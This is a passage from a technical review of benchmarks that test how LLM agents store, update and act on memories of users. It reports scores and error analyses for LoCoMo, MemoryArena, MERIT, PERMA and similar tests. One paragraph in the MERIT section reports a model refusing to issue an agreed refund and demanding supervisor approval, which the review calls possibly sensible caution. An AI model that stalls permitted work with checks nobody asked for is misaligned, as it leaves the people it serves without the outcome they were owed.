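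For the LLMs, the penalty fell from 32.6 to 17.8 points. This was because more of the history no longer fitted in their context windows, so they lost outdated and current facts together, not because they had become better at forgetting.

The penalty changed some rankings. On monthly histories, MemoryOS and A-Mem had presence scores of 112.8 and 112.0, ahead of Nemori's 105.4. Nemori lost 15.4 points to the penalty, while MemoryOS lost 28.4 and A-Mem lost 29.5, so Nemori rose from fifth to second among the six agents. LangMem came first at all three durations with or without the penalty.

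Outdated memories were not the most common cause of failure. Uddin and colleagues examined 75 wrong answers, 25 for each task, from the best memory agent on that task:

- **Recommending.** In 16 cases the agent used an outdated preference, and in 7 it retrieved only some of the relevant ones. One user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the agent suggested a historical biography.
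- **Remembering.** In 18 cases the agent retrieved only part of what it needed. One project summary left out the collaborators and the risk assessment, which the user had added later.
- **Reasoning.** All 25 errors involved incomplete retrieval. Asked about a budget after several expenses, an agent might say that the user was within it without working out how much was left.

Incomplete retrieval thus accounts for 50 of the 75 errors, which fits the earlier evidence that retrieval is the most common point of failure. The categories do not show whether the missing facts were still in the store.

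### Limits of the comparison

All six memory agents wrote their answers with GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model than most of the four they were compared with. When a history was too long for a model's context window, those four received only the most recent sessions. The gap between the two groups therefore combines the effects of the memory system, the answering model and the missing history.

Uddin and colleagues do not report a baseline for GPT-4o-mini on the same shortened histories without a memory system, which would have helped to separate these effects. The agents' lead on remembering is still informative, because they achieved it with the weaker model. Their low reasoning scores are harder to interpret, since GPT-4o-mini might have made mistakes even with every expense in its prompt. Comparisons among the six agents are fairer, because they all used the same model and received the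 same conversations.

Genies, the company where several of the benchmark's authors work, later tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 without memory systems. On quarterly histories, they scored between 13.0 and 25.2 on remembering, about the same as the earlier models. Recommending scores ranged from 47.6 to 73.1, and GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning scored highest. Of 24 reasoning scores, 22 were zero, and the other two, 10.0 and 5.0, were from Claude Fable 5.

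This spot check covered only one persona, the academic researcher. If Memora's questions are spread evenly, each weekly or monthly score is based on five questions and each quarterly score on ten. The zeros are consistent with the main results but cannot be used to measure the size of any improvement. The check also did not measure how a newer model would perform with a good memory system, which a developer would most want to know.

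### Selective forgetting in MemoryAgentBench

Hu and colleagues test updating with impersonal facts. They describe FactConsolidation, a task in their MemoryAgentBench benchmark, as a test of selective forgetting. The agent reads a long numbered list in which later statements contradict earlier ones, and is told that higher-numbered statements are newer. Most of the replacements are false in the real world. For example, the list first gives the capital of India as New Delhi and later as Grosseto.

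As in LoCoMo, the questions are single-hop or multi-hop. A multi-hop question might require finding someone's spouse and then the place where the spouse died. The lists range from about 6,000 to 262,000 tokens, with 100 questions of each type at each length. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the longest list:

| System | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the list directly | 60 | 5 |
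| HippoRAG 2 | 54 | 5 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 48 | 3 |
| MemGPT | 28 | 3 |
| Mem0 | 18 | 2 |
| Zep | 7 | 3 |

No system in the original comparison exceeded 7 per cent on the multi-hop questions. Much of the difficulty came from the length of the list. On the shortest list, the reasoning model o4-mini correctly answered 100 per cent of the single-hop questions and 80 per cent of the multi-hop ones. At 32,000 tokens, its scores fell to 61 and 14 per cent. GPT-4o's context window holds less than half of the longest list, so the model could not have received all the facts.

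In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested how much of the task a simple program could solve without a language model. The program sorts the statements by subject and relation, keeps the last statement for each pair and looks up the answer. Across all list lengths, it answered 80.25 per cent of the 800 questions correctly, compared with 75.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the longest list, it answered 88 per cent of single-hop and 36 per cent of multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 78 and 28 per cent for GPT-5-mini, a later addition to the benchmark's published results.

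The audit also found 67 questions whose official answer depends on a statement that the list has already replaced. One question leads to the capital of India, and the official answer is New Delhi, although the newest statement says Grosseto, so an agent that follows the instructions is marked wrong. Such questions make up about a third of the multi-hop set on the longest list. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 84.7 per cent of the questions where the simple program succeeded, but 10.4 per cent of these 67. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call the answers ambiguous rather than wrong, but the low multi-hop scores overstate how badly agents forget.

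Other multi-hop failures occur before the agent has to choose between old and new facts. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini extracted both groups of facts it needed for only 34 of 100 multi-hop questions. When it failed, it had usually merged two different relations into one. Agents can also fail after retrieving the statements they need. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested an agent that used keyword search to retrieve ten passages per question. For 496 of the 800 questions, those passages contained every statement the simple program had used, but the agent answered only 262 of the 496 correctly.

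Newer methods do better by managing versions explicitly. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) describes a system that marks older versions as inactive instead of erasing them. With the model Kimi, the system scored 59 per cent on fact consolidation, compared with 41 and 45 per cent for two other memory methods. Its advantage reached 26 points with another model.

FactConsolidation is a useful test of whether an agent can apply a clear rule about recency over a long text. But people rarely number the facts they mention in real conversations, and a user who mentions a new diet seldom says which old memory it replaces. The false replacements also contradict what the model learned in training, which would not happen with a fact about what one particular person eats. The task does not test deletion either. When Yang ran it on six systems, adding an LLM to handle changes changed none of the scores,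 although the same addition had raised ForgetEval results by more than 20 points.

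## Acting on what is remembered

Utilisation fails when an agent has the right memory in its prompt and still does the wrong thing. A test of utilisation therefore has to check the agent's behaviour as well as its prompt.

Suppose the invented user's assistant puts walnut pesto in the June dinner plan despite her partner's nut allergy. The allergy may have been *missing* from the prompt because the system failed to store or retrieve it. The agent may have *ignored* it and planned the same dinners as it would have otherwise. Or the agent may have *misapplied* it, for example by swapping the pesto's usual pine nuts for walnuts. The first is a fault in an earlier stage, while the other two are failures of utilisation. The plan looks the same in each case, so the evaluator has to know whether the prompt included the allergy and, ideally, what the agent would have planned without it.

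Yuan and colleagues checked both in their LoCoMo experiment. GPT-5-mini answered each question once with retrieved memories and once without, and an LLM judge compared the two answers. When they were the same, the researchers classed the memory as ignored. This happened for 6.6 to 29.2 per cent of questions, depending on how the system stored and searched its memories. The label is too broad because it includes cases where the retrieved memories lacked the needed information. Keyword search over extracted facts had the highest rate of ignored memories, and it also failed most often to supply that information.

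A stricter count, limited to wrong answers given when the system had retrieved something relevant, came to 4 to 8 per cent of all questions. Including the rare answers that contradicted the retrieved text, the model failed on 8 to 12 per cent of the questions for which retrieval had succeeded. That rate is low, but LoCoMo's questions are explicitly about the fact needed. An agent carrying out a task has to notice that a memory matters when the request doesn't mention it, and then act on it correctly.

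### How MERIT tests action

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, present MERIT, a benchmark in which an agent needs a remembered fact to complete a task. The agent works in customer support, IT operations or personal assistance, and has tools that read and change a database. Sessions come in linked groups. In customer support, a group might proceed as follows:

1. In a *plant* session, the customer and the agent agree on a partial refund, and the customer says not to issue it yet.
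2. In an *update* session, which only the hardest tasks include, they change the amount.
3. In a *probe* session, the customer asks for the agreed refund without repeating the amount.
4. A program checks whether the database now shows the latest agreed refund.

Each group also contains independent sessions, which need no memory and show whether the agent can do this kind of work at all.

Two safeguards keep the agent from succeeding without memory. When a program generates the tasks, a leak check confirms that the needed value appears neither in the probe session's input nor in the initial database. As a second safeguard, Mishra and Mishra now count a probe as a success only if the database changes from wrong to right during the probe session. In early runs, some agents had issued the refund during the plant session, so the later probe looked like a success although the agent did nothing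 in it. In 9,940 sessions, 22 probes began with the database already correct, and these count as failures.

The study compares six memory conditions with the same agent, tools and instructions:

- no memory
- full transcripts of earlier sessions
- embedding search over earlier sessions
- a summary that an LLM rewrites after every session
- a store of extracted facts, in which new values overwrite old ones
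- the fact store combined with embedding search.

The first experiments used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. Without memory, it completed none of the probes in any domain or at any difficulty level, but 83 to 100 per cent of the independent sessions. The tasks were therefore within its ability, and it could not complete the probes by luck.

### Results on revised facts

Agents using embedding search succeeded on 90 to 100 per cent of probes that depended on one fact that had not changed. When the fact had changed, their success rate fell to 70 per cent in customer support, 35 per cent in IT operations and 45 per cent in personal assistance. On the same tasks, agents given full transcripts succeeded 95 to 100 per cent of the time, and those using the fact store 75 to 100 per cent.

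Across the three domains, embedding search put the latest value in the prompt in 55 probes, and the agent acted on it in 30 of those. The scores come in steps of five percentage points, which implies 20 probes per domain, or 60 in total. If so, the search found the latest value about 92 per cent of the time and would have scored well on a retrieval-only test, even though the agent completed only half of the tasks.

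A program checked whether the agent had acted on a value by looking for that value in the agent's tool calls. A person who reviewed 100 sessions agreed with the program on 93. In the other seven, the agent had used the value but the program had missed it, usually because the format had changed. The true share of unused values is therefore probably somewhat below the reported 45 per cent.

### Utilisation or updating

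Mishra and Mishra describe the 25 remaining cases as ignored memories, but the agent often had a reason to hesitate. The search returned old and new values together, with no dates to show which was newer. In the session records, the agent sometimes chose the old value, sometimes averaged the two and sometimes asked the user which amount was right. The description does not fit the cases where it asked, because the agent had found a contradiction that the memory system left unresolved.

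Two results suggest that these failures come from problems with updating. The fact store, which overwrites old values, avoided most of them. Adding embedding search to it brought the old values back and lowered success in every domain, to between 50 and 80 per cent. In a separate test, Mishra and Mishra added outdated records at a rate of 30 per cent. This cut the combined system's success in customer support by 25 points, the only effect in that test to remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

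However, full transcripts also contain both values, and the agent almost always chose the correct one from them because the sessions were in order. Similarly, in Murshed's experiment with outdated facts, adding a year to each statement helped about as much as deleting the old versions. In these cases, the agent could resolve the conflict when it knew the order of events, so the main fault was that the memory system discarded the order or did not pass it on.

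The choice of agent model still affects the results. Mishra and Mishra repeated the test with two larger or newer models as the agent, keeping the models that wrote and searched the memories the same. The table shows the percentage of probes with revised facts that each agent completed. The figures for GPT-4.1 mini are averages of three runs, and the others are from single runs.

| Memory | Domain | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
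|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | Customer support | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| | IT operations | 95 | 45 | 38 |
| | Personal assistance | 30 | 60 | 37 |
| Rewritten summary | Customer support | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| | IT operations | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| | Personal assistance | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fact store | Customer support | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| | IT operations | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| | Personal assistance | 70 | 90 | 90 |

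In IT operations, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded about twice as often as GPT-4.1 when both used the same search method, perhaps because it made better use of clues in the wording of the retrieved text. Some of the difference could be chance, since scores can vary widely between runs. In customer support, GPT-4.1 mini with embedding search scored 45, 90 and 75 per cent in three runs.

Tasks that need several facts, none of them revised, give cleaner evidence about utilisation because the agent cannot confuse an outdated value with the current one. In customer support, GPT-4.1 mini completed only 60 per cent of these tasks, even with full transcripts in its prompt that contained every fact it needed. The agent tended to act on the facts closest to the wording of the request and leave out the rest. A dinner request could fail in the same way if the agent considered the user's diet but overlooked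 her partner's allergy, which is less obviously related to the request.

### Newer models and a cautious agent

Mishra and Mishra later tested two newer models on revised facts in customer support. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern. It completed 75 per cent of probes with embedding search, 90 per cent with the combined system, 100 per cent with full transcripts, summaries or the fact store, and none without memory.

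Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75 per cent of the probes with full transcripts, while the smaller models completed them all. It often quoted the right amount but declined to pay it. It objected that the evidence for the revised refund led back "only to my own confirmation messages", which repeated what the customer had said, and asked for a supervisor's approval. This caution may be sensible, since a customer who renegotiates a refund over several chats resembles a fraudster, but the database check still counts it as a failure. Mishra and Mishra recommend comparing each model's score with its own score on full transcripts, to separate such caution from a failure of memory.

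Two independent researchers ran the study, which is small. The users follow scripts, each condition has about 20 probes per domain, and the memory systems are the researchers' own versions of common designs. The details of these versions greatly affected the results. In the first version of the summary condition, the system cut off old text, and the agent completed 0 to 15 per cent of the probes that involved revised facts. With summaries written by an LLM, it completed 70 to 100 per cent. The results therefore do not rank the designs themselves, but they show that an agent can fail even when the needed fact is in its prompt.

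### How MemoryArena links its tasks

In MERIT, each probe needs only a few actions, and the user supplies the facts. In MemoryArena, by He and colleagues, the agent also has to remember what it did and found earlier. The benchmark has 701 tasks, with an average of 6.9 linked subtasks and 57 actions each:

| Environment | Tasks | Subtasks per task | Example of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 150 | 6 | A television mount has to suit the soundbar bought earlier |
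| Group travel | 270 | 5–9 | One traveller wants a breakfast priced within 10 per cent of another's lunch |
| Web search | 221 | 2–16 | Each step adds a condition that the final answer must meet |
| Mathematics and physics | 60 | 2–16 | A later result depends on an earlier one from the same research paper |

Each subtask is a separate session. Before subtask *sᵢ*, the memory system *M* supplies a memory *mᵢ*. The agent then acts, and the environment responds with search results, prices or other feedback. Afterwards, the system adds the record of these actions and observations, *hᵢ*, to its memory:

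*mᵢ* = Retrieve(*M*, *sᵢ*), then *M* ← Update(*M*, *hᵢ*).

In this loop of memory, action and feedback, the agent's mistakes also enter its memory. In one published web search example, the agent must first name a person who took an undergraduate degree at one university and postgraduate degrees at another. It answers Barack Obama, then tries to fit each new condition to him and gives him as its final answer with 95 per cent confidence. The agent faithfully used what it remembered, which was a bad guess. The first step was also a poor test, because many people fit that description.

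He and colleagues report two main scores. The *progress score* is the share of subtasks the agent completes correctly, averaged over tasks:

PS = (1/*N*) Σ (subtasks passed in task *i* / subtasks in task *i*).

The *success rate* is the share of whole tasks completed. In shopping and travel, every purchase or every traveller's plan must be correct. In the other environments, only the final answer counts, so success can exceed progress. In web search, the agent using keyword search as its memory answered 28 per cent of the final questions correctly but only 9 per cent of the steps. The final prompt contains the whole original question, so an agent can answer it without having solved the earlier steps.

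### Results on MemoryArena

He and colleagues tested four models that received the full history and nine memory systems connected to GPT-5-mini. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for GPT-5-mini alone:

| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 1 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 50 |
| Search systems, average of four | 0 | 0 | 19 | 23 | 48 |
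| Memory agents, average of five | 0 | 0 | 15 | 16 | 33 |

The memory agents, which include Mem0 and Letta, extract or reorganise information, while two of the four search systems work on the original text. External memory clearly helped only in web search, where the record of a task averages more than 120,000 tokens. It did not help in shopping or travel. The physics figures come from 20 tasks, so a score of 50 per cent has a standard error of about 11 points.

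Among the four models that received the full history, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on shopping, at 12 per cent. The near-zero scores partly reflect strict scoring. An agent that made 54 per cent of purchases correctly, the average for the search systems, would complete all six only about 2.5 per cent of the time if the purchases were independent. Travel scoring is even stricter, because each traveller's itinerary can have up to 30 items and a single error in anyone's plan fails the whole task. He and colleagues therefore also report the share of individual travel constraints satisfied, which was 52 per cent for GPT-5-mini with the full history.

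Another measure was the share of tasks in which the agent got each successive subtask right. This share fell at later subtasks for every method. For agents given the full history, it fell fastest in web search, where the text grows fastest. In tasks that reuse exact details, such as an earlier restaurant or equation, retrieval systems held up better than memory agents that condense what they store.

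In *MemoryLake on MemoryArena*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark with GPT-5-mini and four memory configurations, including their company's product, MemoryLake. No configuration succeeded on any of the 30 travel tasks they sampled. The only success in 150 shopping tasks came when the model had the full history. With the full history, GPT-5-mini made 30 per cent of purchases correctly, compared with 58 per cent in the original study, so the two studies may have scored purchases differently.

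The rerun also revealed faults in the published software. When the web search agent gave no answer, the program could drop the question from the results instead of scoring it zero. Mem0's service rejected records longer than 100,000 tokens, so the agent didn't reach the final question in any of 20 searches. Its original score of zero therefore reflected the size limit rather than how well it used what it remembered. After Zhan and colleagues shortened the records, it answered three of the 20 final questions correctly.

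### Memory or task difficulty

A low score on a hard task does not show that memory failed. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the agent had to buy the cheapest suitable moisturiser. GPT-5-mini bought the first one it looked at for $19.99 and never found another at $13.45. It had forgotten nothing, but it did not compare the options, as other models did before buying the cheaper one.

Other examples do involve memory, and they show that condensing an agent's history can help or hurt. In one travel task, a traveller wanted a breakfast priced close to her friend Rebecca's $48 lunch. With the full history of about 20,000 characters in its prompt, including the price of the lunch, the agent chose a $19 restaurant. With a 3,000-character summary from MemGPT that also included the price, it chose a $45 restaurant. In another task, MemGPT's summary left out the group's departure city and date,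 so the agent searched for flights from the wrong city on the wrong day.

He et al. tried to measure the two kinds of failure separately. They first grouped travel constraints by how many earlier decisions each one depended on, and gave the agent the full history. The agent satisfied 48 per cent of the constraints that depended on no earlier decisions, 29 per cent of those that depended on one and 15 per cent of those that depended on four. Since the prompt contained all the information, they attribute the decline to the agent's difficulty reasoning over it. But the agent also failed on about half of the constraints that depended on no earlier decisions, and better memory would not have helped with those.

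They then approximated a perfect memory by giving the agent the correct results of earlier subtasks and short notes on how to proceed. Success rates, in per cent, rose in every environment tested:

| | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 1 | 0 | 6 | 26 |
| With correct earlier results and notes | 2.6 | 5 | 11 | 42 |

He et al. interpret the remaining failures as evidence that agents cannot use what they remember. A simpler explanation is that the agent could not do the task, for instance because it did not compare prices, and the test does not distinguish between the two. The test suggests a rough upper limit on what better memory alone could add for this agent, which is high in mathematics and low in shopping. The limit is rough because no one can list in advance everything that a perfect memory would supply.

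A rerun with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changes the picture for travel. He and colleagues conclude that the comparison between types of memory stayed the same, but the percentage of constraints satisfied shows a large shift:

| Memory | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 52 | 89 |
| MemoRAG, a more elaborate search system | 50 | 47 |
| Embedding search | 50 | 42 |
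| Letta | 35 | 15 |
| Mem0 with graph | 24 | 12 |

GPT-5-mini did about equally well with the full history and with the search systems, which suggests that the agent's ability was the main limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied most of the constraints with the full history but fewer than half with any memory system, so the memory systems had become the main limit for the stronger agent. Both models had a success rate of zero in every row, so the headline score did not show this change at all.

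### The comparison with LoCoMo

He and colleagues say that agents with "near-saturated performance" on benchmarks like LoCoMo do poorly on MemoryArena. They do not report LoCoMo scores for the systems they tested, so their experiment does not show this for those systems. At least one of them, Mem0, may have been far from saturation. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) reports that Mem0 scored 61 per cent on LoCoMo with GPT-4.1 mini, although its later production version scored above 90.

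The same paper supplies a better example in its own system, DeMem, which scored 92 per cent on LoCoMo and had an average success rate of 24 per cent on MemoryArena. DeMem keeps two histories apart only if they call for different actions. If Δ(*h*, *a*) is the loss from taking action *a* when the true history is *h*, the distance between histories *h* and *h*′ for a given request is

*d*(*h*, *h*′) = minₐ max{Δ(*h*, *a*), Δ(*h*′, *a*)}.

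Suppose the partner is allergic to all nuts in one history and only to peanuts in another. The distance between the two histories is small for a dinner request, because a nut-free meal suits both, but large for a question about whether he can eat almonds, because no single answer is right for both. DeMem approximates this rule by checking whether memories lead to conflicting answers.

DeMem had the highest average score on both LoCoMo and MemoryArena, so its LoCoMo score correctly indicated its rank on MemoryArena. The comparison with other systems is less reliable, because the MemoryArena baselines appear to come from the original study, which mostly used GPT-5-mini, rather than from a matched run. The figures for the full history are labelled GPT-4.1 mini, but they nearly match the average that He and colleagues reported for four different models.

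Paul, Sharma and Sareen (2026), in *GAAMA*, made the closest like-for-like comparison. They ran five memory systems, including their own, GAAMA, on both benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini. They left out shopping and kept only what an agent could answer from memory, which in travel meant the places that one traveller asked to share with another. After each step, they added the correct answer to memory, so mistakes did not accumulate. The table gives the average scores in per cent:

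| System | LoCoMo | Web search | Shared places in travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAAMA | 79.1 | 76.6 | 48.6 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Mem0 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 17.9 |
| A-Mem | 61.7 | 76.3 | 40.9 |
| Nemori | 52.1 | 74.0 | 12.8 |

Web search scores here were above 69 per cent, whereas the highest success rate in He and colleagues' study was 35 per cent, achieved by MemoRAG with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scoring differs, but most of the gap is probably because the agents here could recall the answers rather than find them. This suggests that much of the original task's difficulty lies in searching the web.

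The travel test revealed failures that LoCoMo can miss. Mem0 beat A-Mem by about 7 points on LoCoMo but trailed it by 23 on the travel test's shared places. With Mem0 and Nemori, the needed place reached the prompt for only 15 to 17 per cent of items. Mem0 tended to store a summary of the options without the traveller's choice, so most of its failures came from missing facts rather than from failing to use facts in the prompt. LoCoMo and the travel test still ranked the five systems in the same order, except that Mem0 and A-Mem changed places.

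### Trusting memory too much

In the failures so far, the agent usually made too little use of what it knew. *MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) found signs of agents relying on it too much. The benchmark has 161 service tasks in which a simulated customer returns to an assistant after earlier sessions. To succeed, the assistant has to leave the database in the right state, give a satisfactory reply and make the expected tool calls.

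Gemma 4 31B, the best of five models, succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78.3 per cent of tasks, and in all three attempts on 47.8 per cent. The most common fault was a missing tool call, usually a look-up, such as checking the customer's current membership benefits, and seldom the action itself. Merin and colleagues conclude that the agents treated the earlier sessions as a reliable guide to the present. That is plausible, but the models may skip such checks anyway, and showing that the history caused the omissions would require a comparison with runs that had no earlier sessions. Some of the failures were harmless in practice because the final database was correct.

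Momento penalises agents for acting on a remembered value without checking it, whereas in MERIT agents can succeed only by acting on what they remember. The difference is whether the agent can look the value up. A membership level is in the company's database and may have changed since the last session, so the agent should check it. The refund agreed in MERIT exists only in earlier conversations, because the leak check keeps it out of the database. No tool can confirm the partner's allergy either, so the agent has to rely on its memory or ask the user.

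## How end-to-end personalisation tests are designed

People call a memory test "end-to-end" either because it runs every stage of the memory lifecycle, from the raw sessions to the agent's output, or because it scores an outcome the user cares about. LongMemEval runs every stage, but mostly scores whether the agent can state a fact. A test that gives a model the user's correct profile and grades its dinner plan scores such an outcome, but skips writing, updating and retrieving memories. A full test of personalisation has to start from the raw sessions and score whether the result suits the particular user.

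### From factual answers to live trials

The outcomes a test can score run from cheap and artificial to costly and real:

| Outcome | Example for the invented user | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answer | "She is vegetarian" | Easy to grade and to check | The question names the fact, and nobody has to act on it |
| Tailored reply | A dinner plan | The agent has to notice which memories matter | Many replies are acceptable, so grading is harder |
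| Completed action | A grocery order in a simulated shop | A program can check the result | Poor memory and poor shopping look alike |
| Predicted choice | The recipe she went on to cook | A real decision supplies the answer | People also choose for reasons that no history contains |
| Live A/B test | Whether users keep using the assistant | Real people react to real help | Slow, costly and hard to interpret |

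In an A/B test of memory, a company assigns users at random to the new memory system or the old one. The two groups are then alike on average, so a lasting difference between them probably comes from the memory system. Only a company with many users can run such a test, and it may have to wait months for the new system to collect enough memories to have an effect.

The numbers needed are also large. To detect a difference *d* in a proportion *p*, with conventional error rates, each group needs roughly

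*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

If 30 per cent of users normally return the following week, detecting a rise of one percentage point takes about 33,600 users in each group. If the memory helped only one user in ten, the average effect would be a tenth as large and the test would need a hundred times as many users. Serious but rare failures, such as a forgotten nut allergy, would hardly affect the average return rate. Flattery can also raise the return rate, so even a live test needs to measure whether the help was good.

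Most researchers have no live product, so they build tests from artificial or recorded histories. MemoryCD scores how well an agent predicts what real users did later, but most other personalisation benchmarks score tailored replies or completed actions.

### Simulated and real users

With a simulated user, the tester decides what is true about the person and so knows the right answer. In *AMemGym*, Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026) first have GPT-4.1 write ten questions on which a user might want advice and list the facts each answer depends on. For one user, ideas for a monthly bridge gathering depend on the number of guests and their ages. The model then decides how these facts change over ten periods, invents life events to explain the changes, and writes opening messages that reveal them indirectly. Finally, it writes different advice for each combination of facts, keeping each piece only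 if an LLM can tell which combination it fits.

The agent under test talks to 20 such users and chooses among the advice options at the start and after each period. In a published example, the guests at a user's bridge games had changed from mostly over 50 to a mix of ages, so the right choice was to pair experienced players with younger ones. The agent still treated the guests as mostly over 50 and chose advice for experienced players.

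Two members of the team checked the simulation. They gave the opening messages an average score of 99.1 per cent for revealing the intended facts, and the later conversation 99.2 per cent for staying consistent with them. Using DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4.1 to play the user barely changed the results. Real people are often less clear and consistent than these simulated users, so the test may be easier than real use in that respect.

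Generating a simulated user's data costs about $0.40 and playing the user $0.17, compared with about $13 to run GPT-4.1 as the agent under test. Recording real people costs more than simulating them and raises privacy problems. It also fixes the history in advance, so the tester can't change one fact and see whether the agent's advice changes.

### Stated, implied and drifting preferences

A user can state a preference ("I don't eat meat"), imply it by turning down two steakhouses, or change it over time. PrefEval (Zhao et al., 2025) tests stated and implied preferences separately. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (Han, Liu et al., 2026) tests nine methods on PrefEval, with 50 turns of unrelated conversation as a distraction. Every method scored 6.5 to 19.8 points lower when the preference was only implied, but their ranking stayed the same.

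The choice of benchmark matters much more. The table gives scores for six of the nine methods, including the study's own method, HiPS. The PersonaBench column gives F1 scores for answers to questions about a user's private documents, and the other columns give percentages of correct answers.

| | PrefEval, stated | PrefEval, implied | PersonaMem, 32K | PersonaBench | PERMA, one topic | PERMA, several topics |
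|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 32.4 | 25.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 | 24.1 | 22.9 |
| Embedding search | 47.4 | 32.4 | 52.4 | 32.2 | 51.6 | 36.8 |
| Mem0 | 57.6 | 46.4 | 48.5 | 17.4 | 52.8 | 51.7 |
| A-Mem | 62.3 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 30.1 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| MemSkill | 82.6 | 68.4 | 64.5 | 31.2 | 62.8 | 51.9 |
| HiPS | 89.2 | 69.4 | 73.5 | 32.3 | 67.0 | 56.6 |

Mem0 beat plain embedding search by 14 points on implied preferences and lost to it by almost 15 on PersonaBench, so a developer who ran only one of these tests could conclude that either method was better. The comparison is also uneven because HiPS was trained on part of PersonaMem, which favours it on that benchmark, and MemSkill used a much larger model than most of the others.

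PersonaMem, by Jiang and colleagues (2025), adds simulated users whose circumstances and tastes change over time. Each user holds up to 60 conversations with an assistant, and the histories run to 32,000, 128,000 or a million tokens. The seven types of question cover, among other things, facts the user has shared, the reasons for a change of mind, and recommendations that fit the user's current tastes.

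PersonaMem-v2, the successor to PersonaMem, concentrates on preferences that users never state. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this approach treats every hint as evidence of a lasting preference, when many hints reflect only the situation. For example, someone who turns down a steakhouse may think it is too far away. The paper also finds that PersonaMem's conversations resemble people sharing opinions more than people getting things done.

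### Events in noisy histories

In PERMA, users reveal their preferences while trying to do something. An LLM turns summaries of ten users' interests into 808 events, such as planning a wine tasting, and writes a conversation for each. Some events introduce a preference and others refine it. The events contain 2,166 preference details in total, and the average user's history is about 33,000 tokens long.

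A second version adds the kind of noise real users produce when they leave out what they are talking about, switch topic and come back, contradict themselves, change language or use slang. A third version rewrites the user's requests in the style of real chats and adds unrelated chats to the history, bringing it to about 116,000 tokens.

The noise did not lower every system's accuracy. With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, Memobase's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 73.3 to 68.3 per cent, but MemOS's rose from 81.1 to 85.3. Liu and colleagues suggest that a user who contradicts and then corrects herself draws attention to the preference. MemOS also retrieved twice as much text from the noisy histories, which could explain its gain just as well. Several of the benchmark's creators work for MemOS's developer, as was the case with HaluMem.

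Requests that combined several topics were harder. Depending on the memory system, the agent's first reply satisfied the simulated user for 46 to 55 per cent of requests that drew on one topic and 20 to 33 per cent of those that drew on several.

### Replayed histories and on-policy evaluation

Most benchmarks replay a fixed history written partly by another model. In on-policy evaluation, the agent holds the conversations itself, so a rambling reply or a useful question becomes part of what it has to remember. AMemGym supports both methods, so Cheng and colleagues could measure the difference between them. In the replayed condition, every agent received conversations that GPT-4.1 had held with the same users.

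The table shows ten memory configurations, all using GPT-4.1-mini. Seven are variants of one design, which extracts facts and searches them by embedding. The default variant updates its memory after every two messages, keeps at least four recent messages in the prompt and retrieves 30 entries. The memory score is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect memory.

| Configuration | On-policy score | Replayed score | On-policy rank | Replayed rank |
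|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts, default | 29.1 | 25.3 | 1 | 4 |
| – keeps 8 recent messages | 27.8 | 27.1 | 2 | 2 |
| – retrieves 10 entries | 27.5 | 27.3 | 3 | 1 |
| – updates every 4 messages | 26.2 | 22.9 | 4 | 7 |
| – keeps no recent messages | 26.1 | 26.2 | 5 | 3 |
| – retrieves 50 entries | 25.1 | 24.8 | 6 | 5 |
| – updates every 8 messages | 23.3 | 22.1 | 7 | 8 |
| Embedding search over raw text | 22.7 | 24.1 | 8 | 6 |
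| Full history | 20.3 | 19.8 | 9 | 10 |
| Extracted facts, all in the prompt | 17.2 | 19.9 | 10 | 9 |

Nine of the ten configurations ranked differently on replayed histories than in on-policy evaluation, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that on-policy evaluation is necessary. The two rankings are still similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.79. A developer who relied on the replayed histories would have chosen to retrieve 10 entries and scored 1.6 points below the best on-policy result. When the study compared eight language models without memory systems, the ranking hardly changed, although Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 6.5 points lower on replayed histories and fell from third to fifth. Replayed histories therefore seem adequate for roughly comparing different designs, but less reliable for tuning the settings of one design.

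The experiment may understate the difference because, after the opening message, its simulated users never reveal any of the facts that the test depends on, even if the agent asks. An agent that asks about the guests' ages, for example, gains nothing. With real users, asking good questions is one of the main ways an agent can improve its own memory.

### Observed behaviour and the timing of memory calls

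People also reveal preferences without talking to an assistant. *MobileMem* uses real people's phone activity, with actions in several apps interleaved with their conversations with an assistant. A program joins each person's sessions into one continuous history, and the memory system must answer questions that draw on different apps and times. Behaviour can show tastes that people don't think to mention, but it is ambiguous. If the invented user orders salmon after March, she may be buying it for a guest. The benchmark also scores answers to questions, so its histories are more realistic than the outcome it measures.

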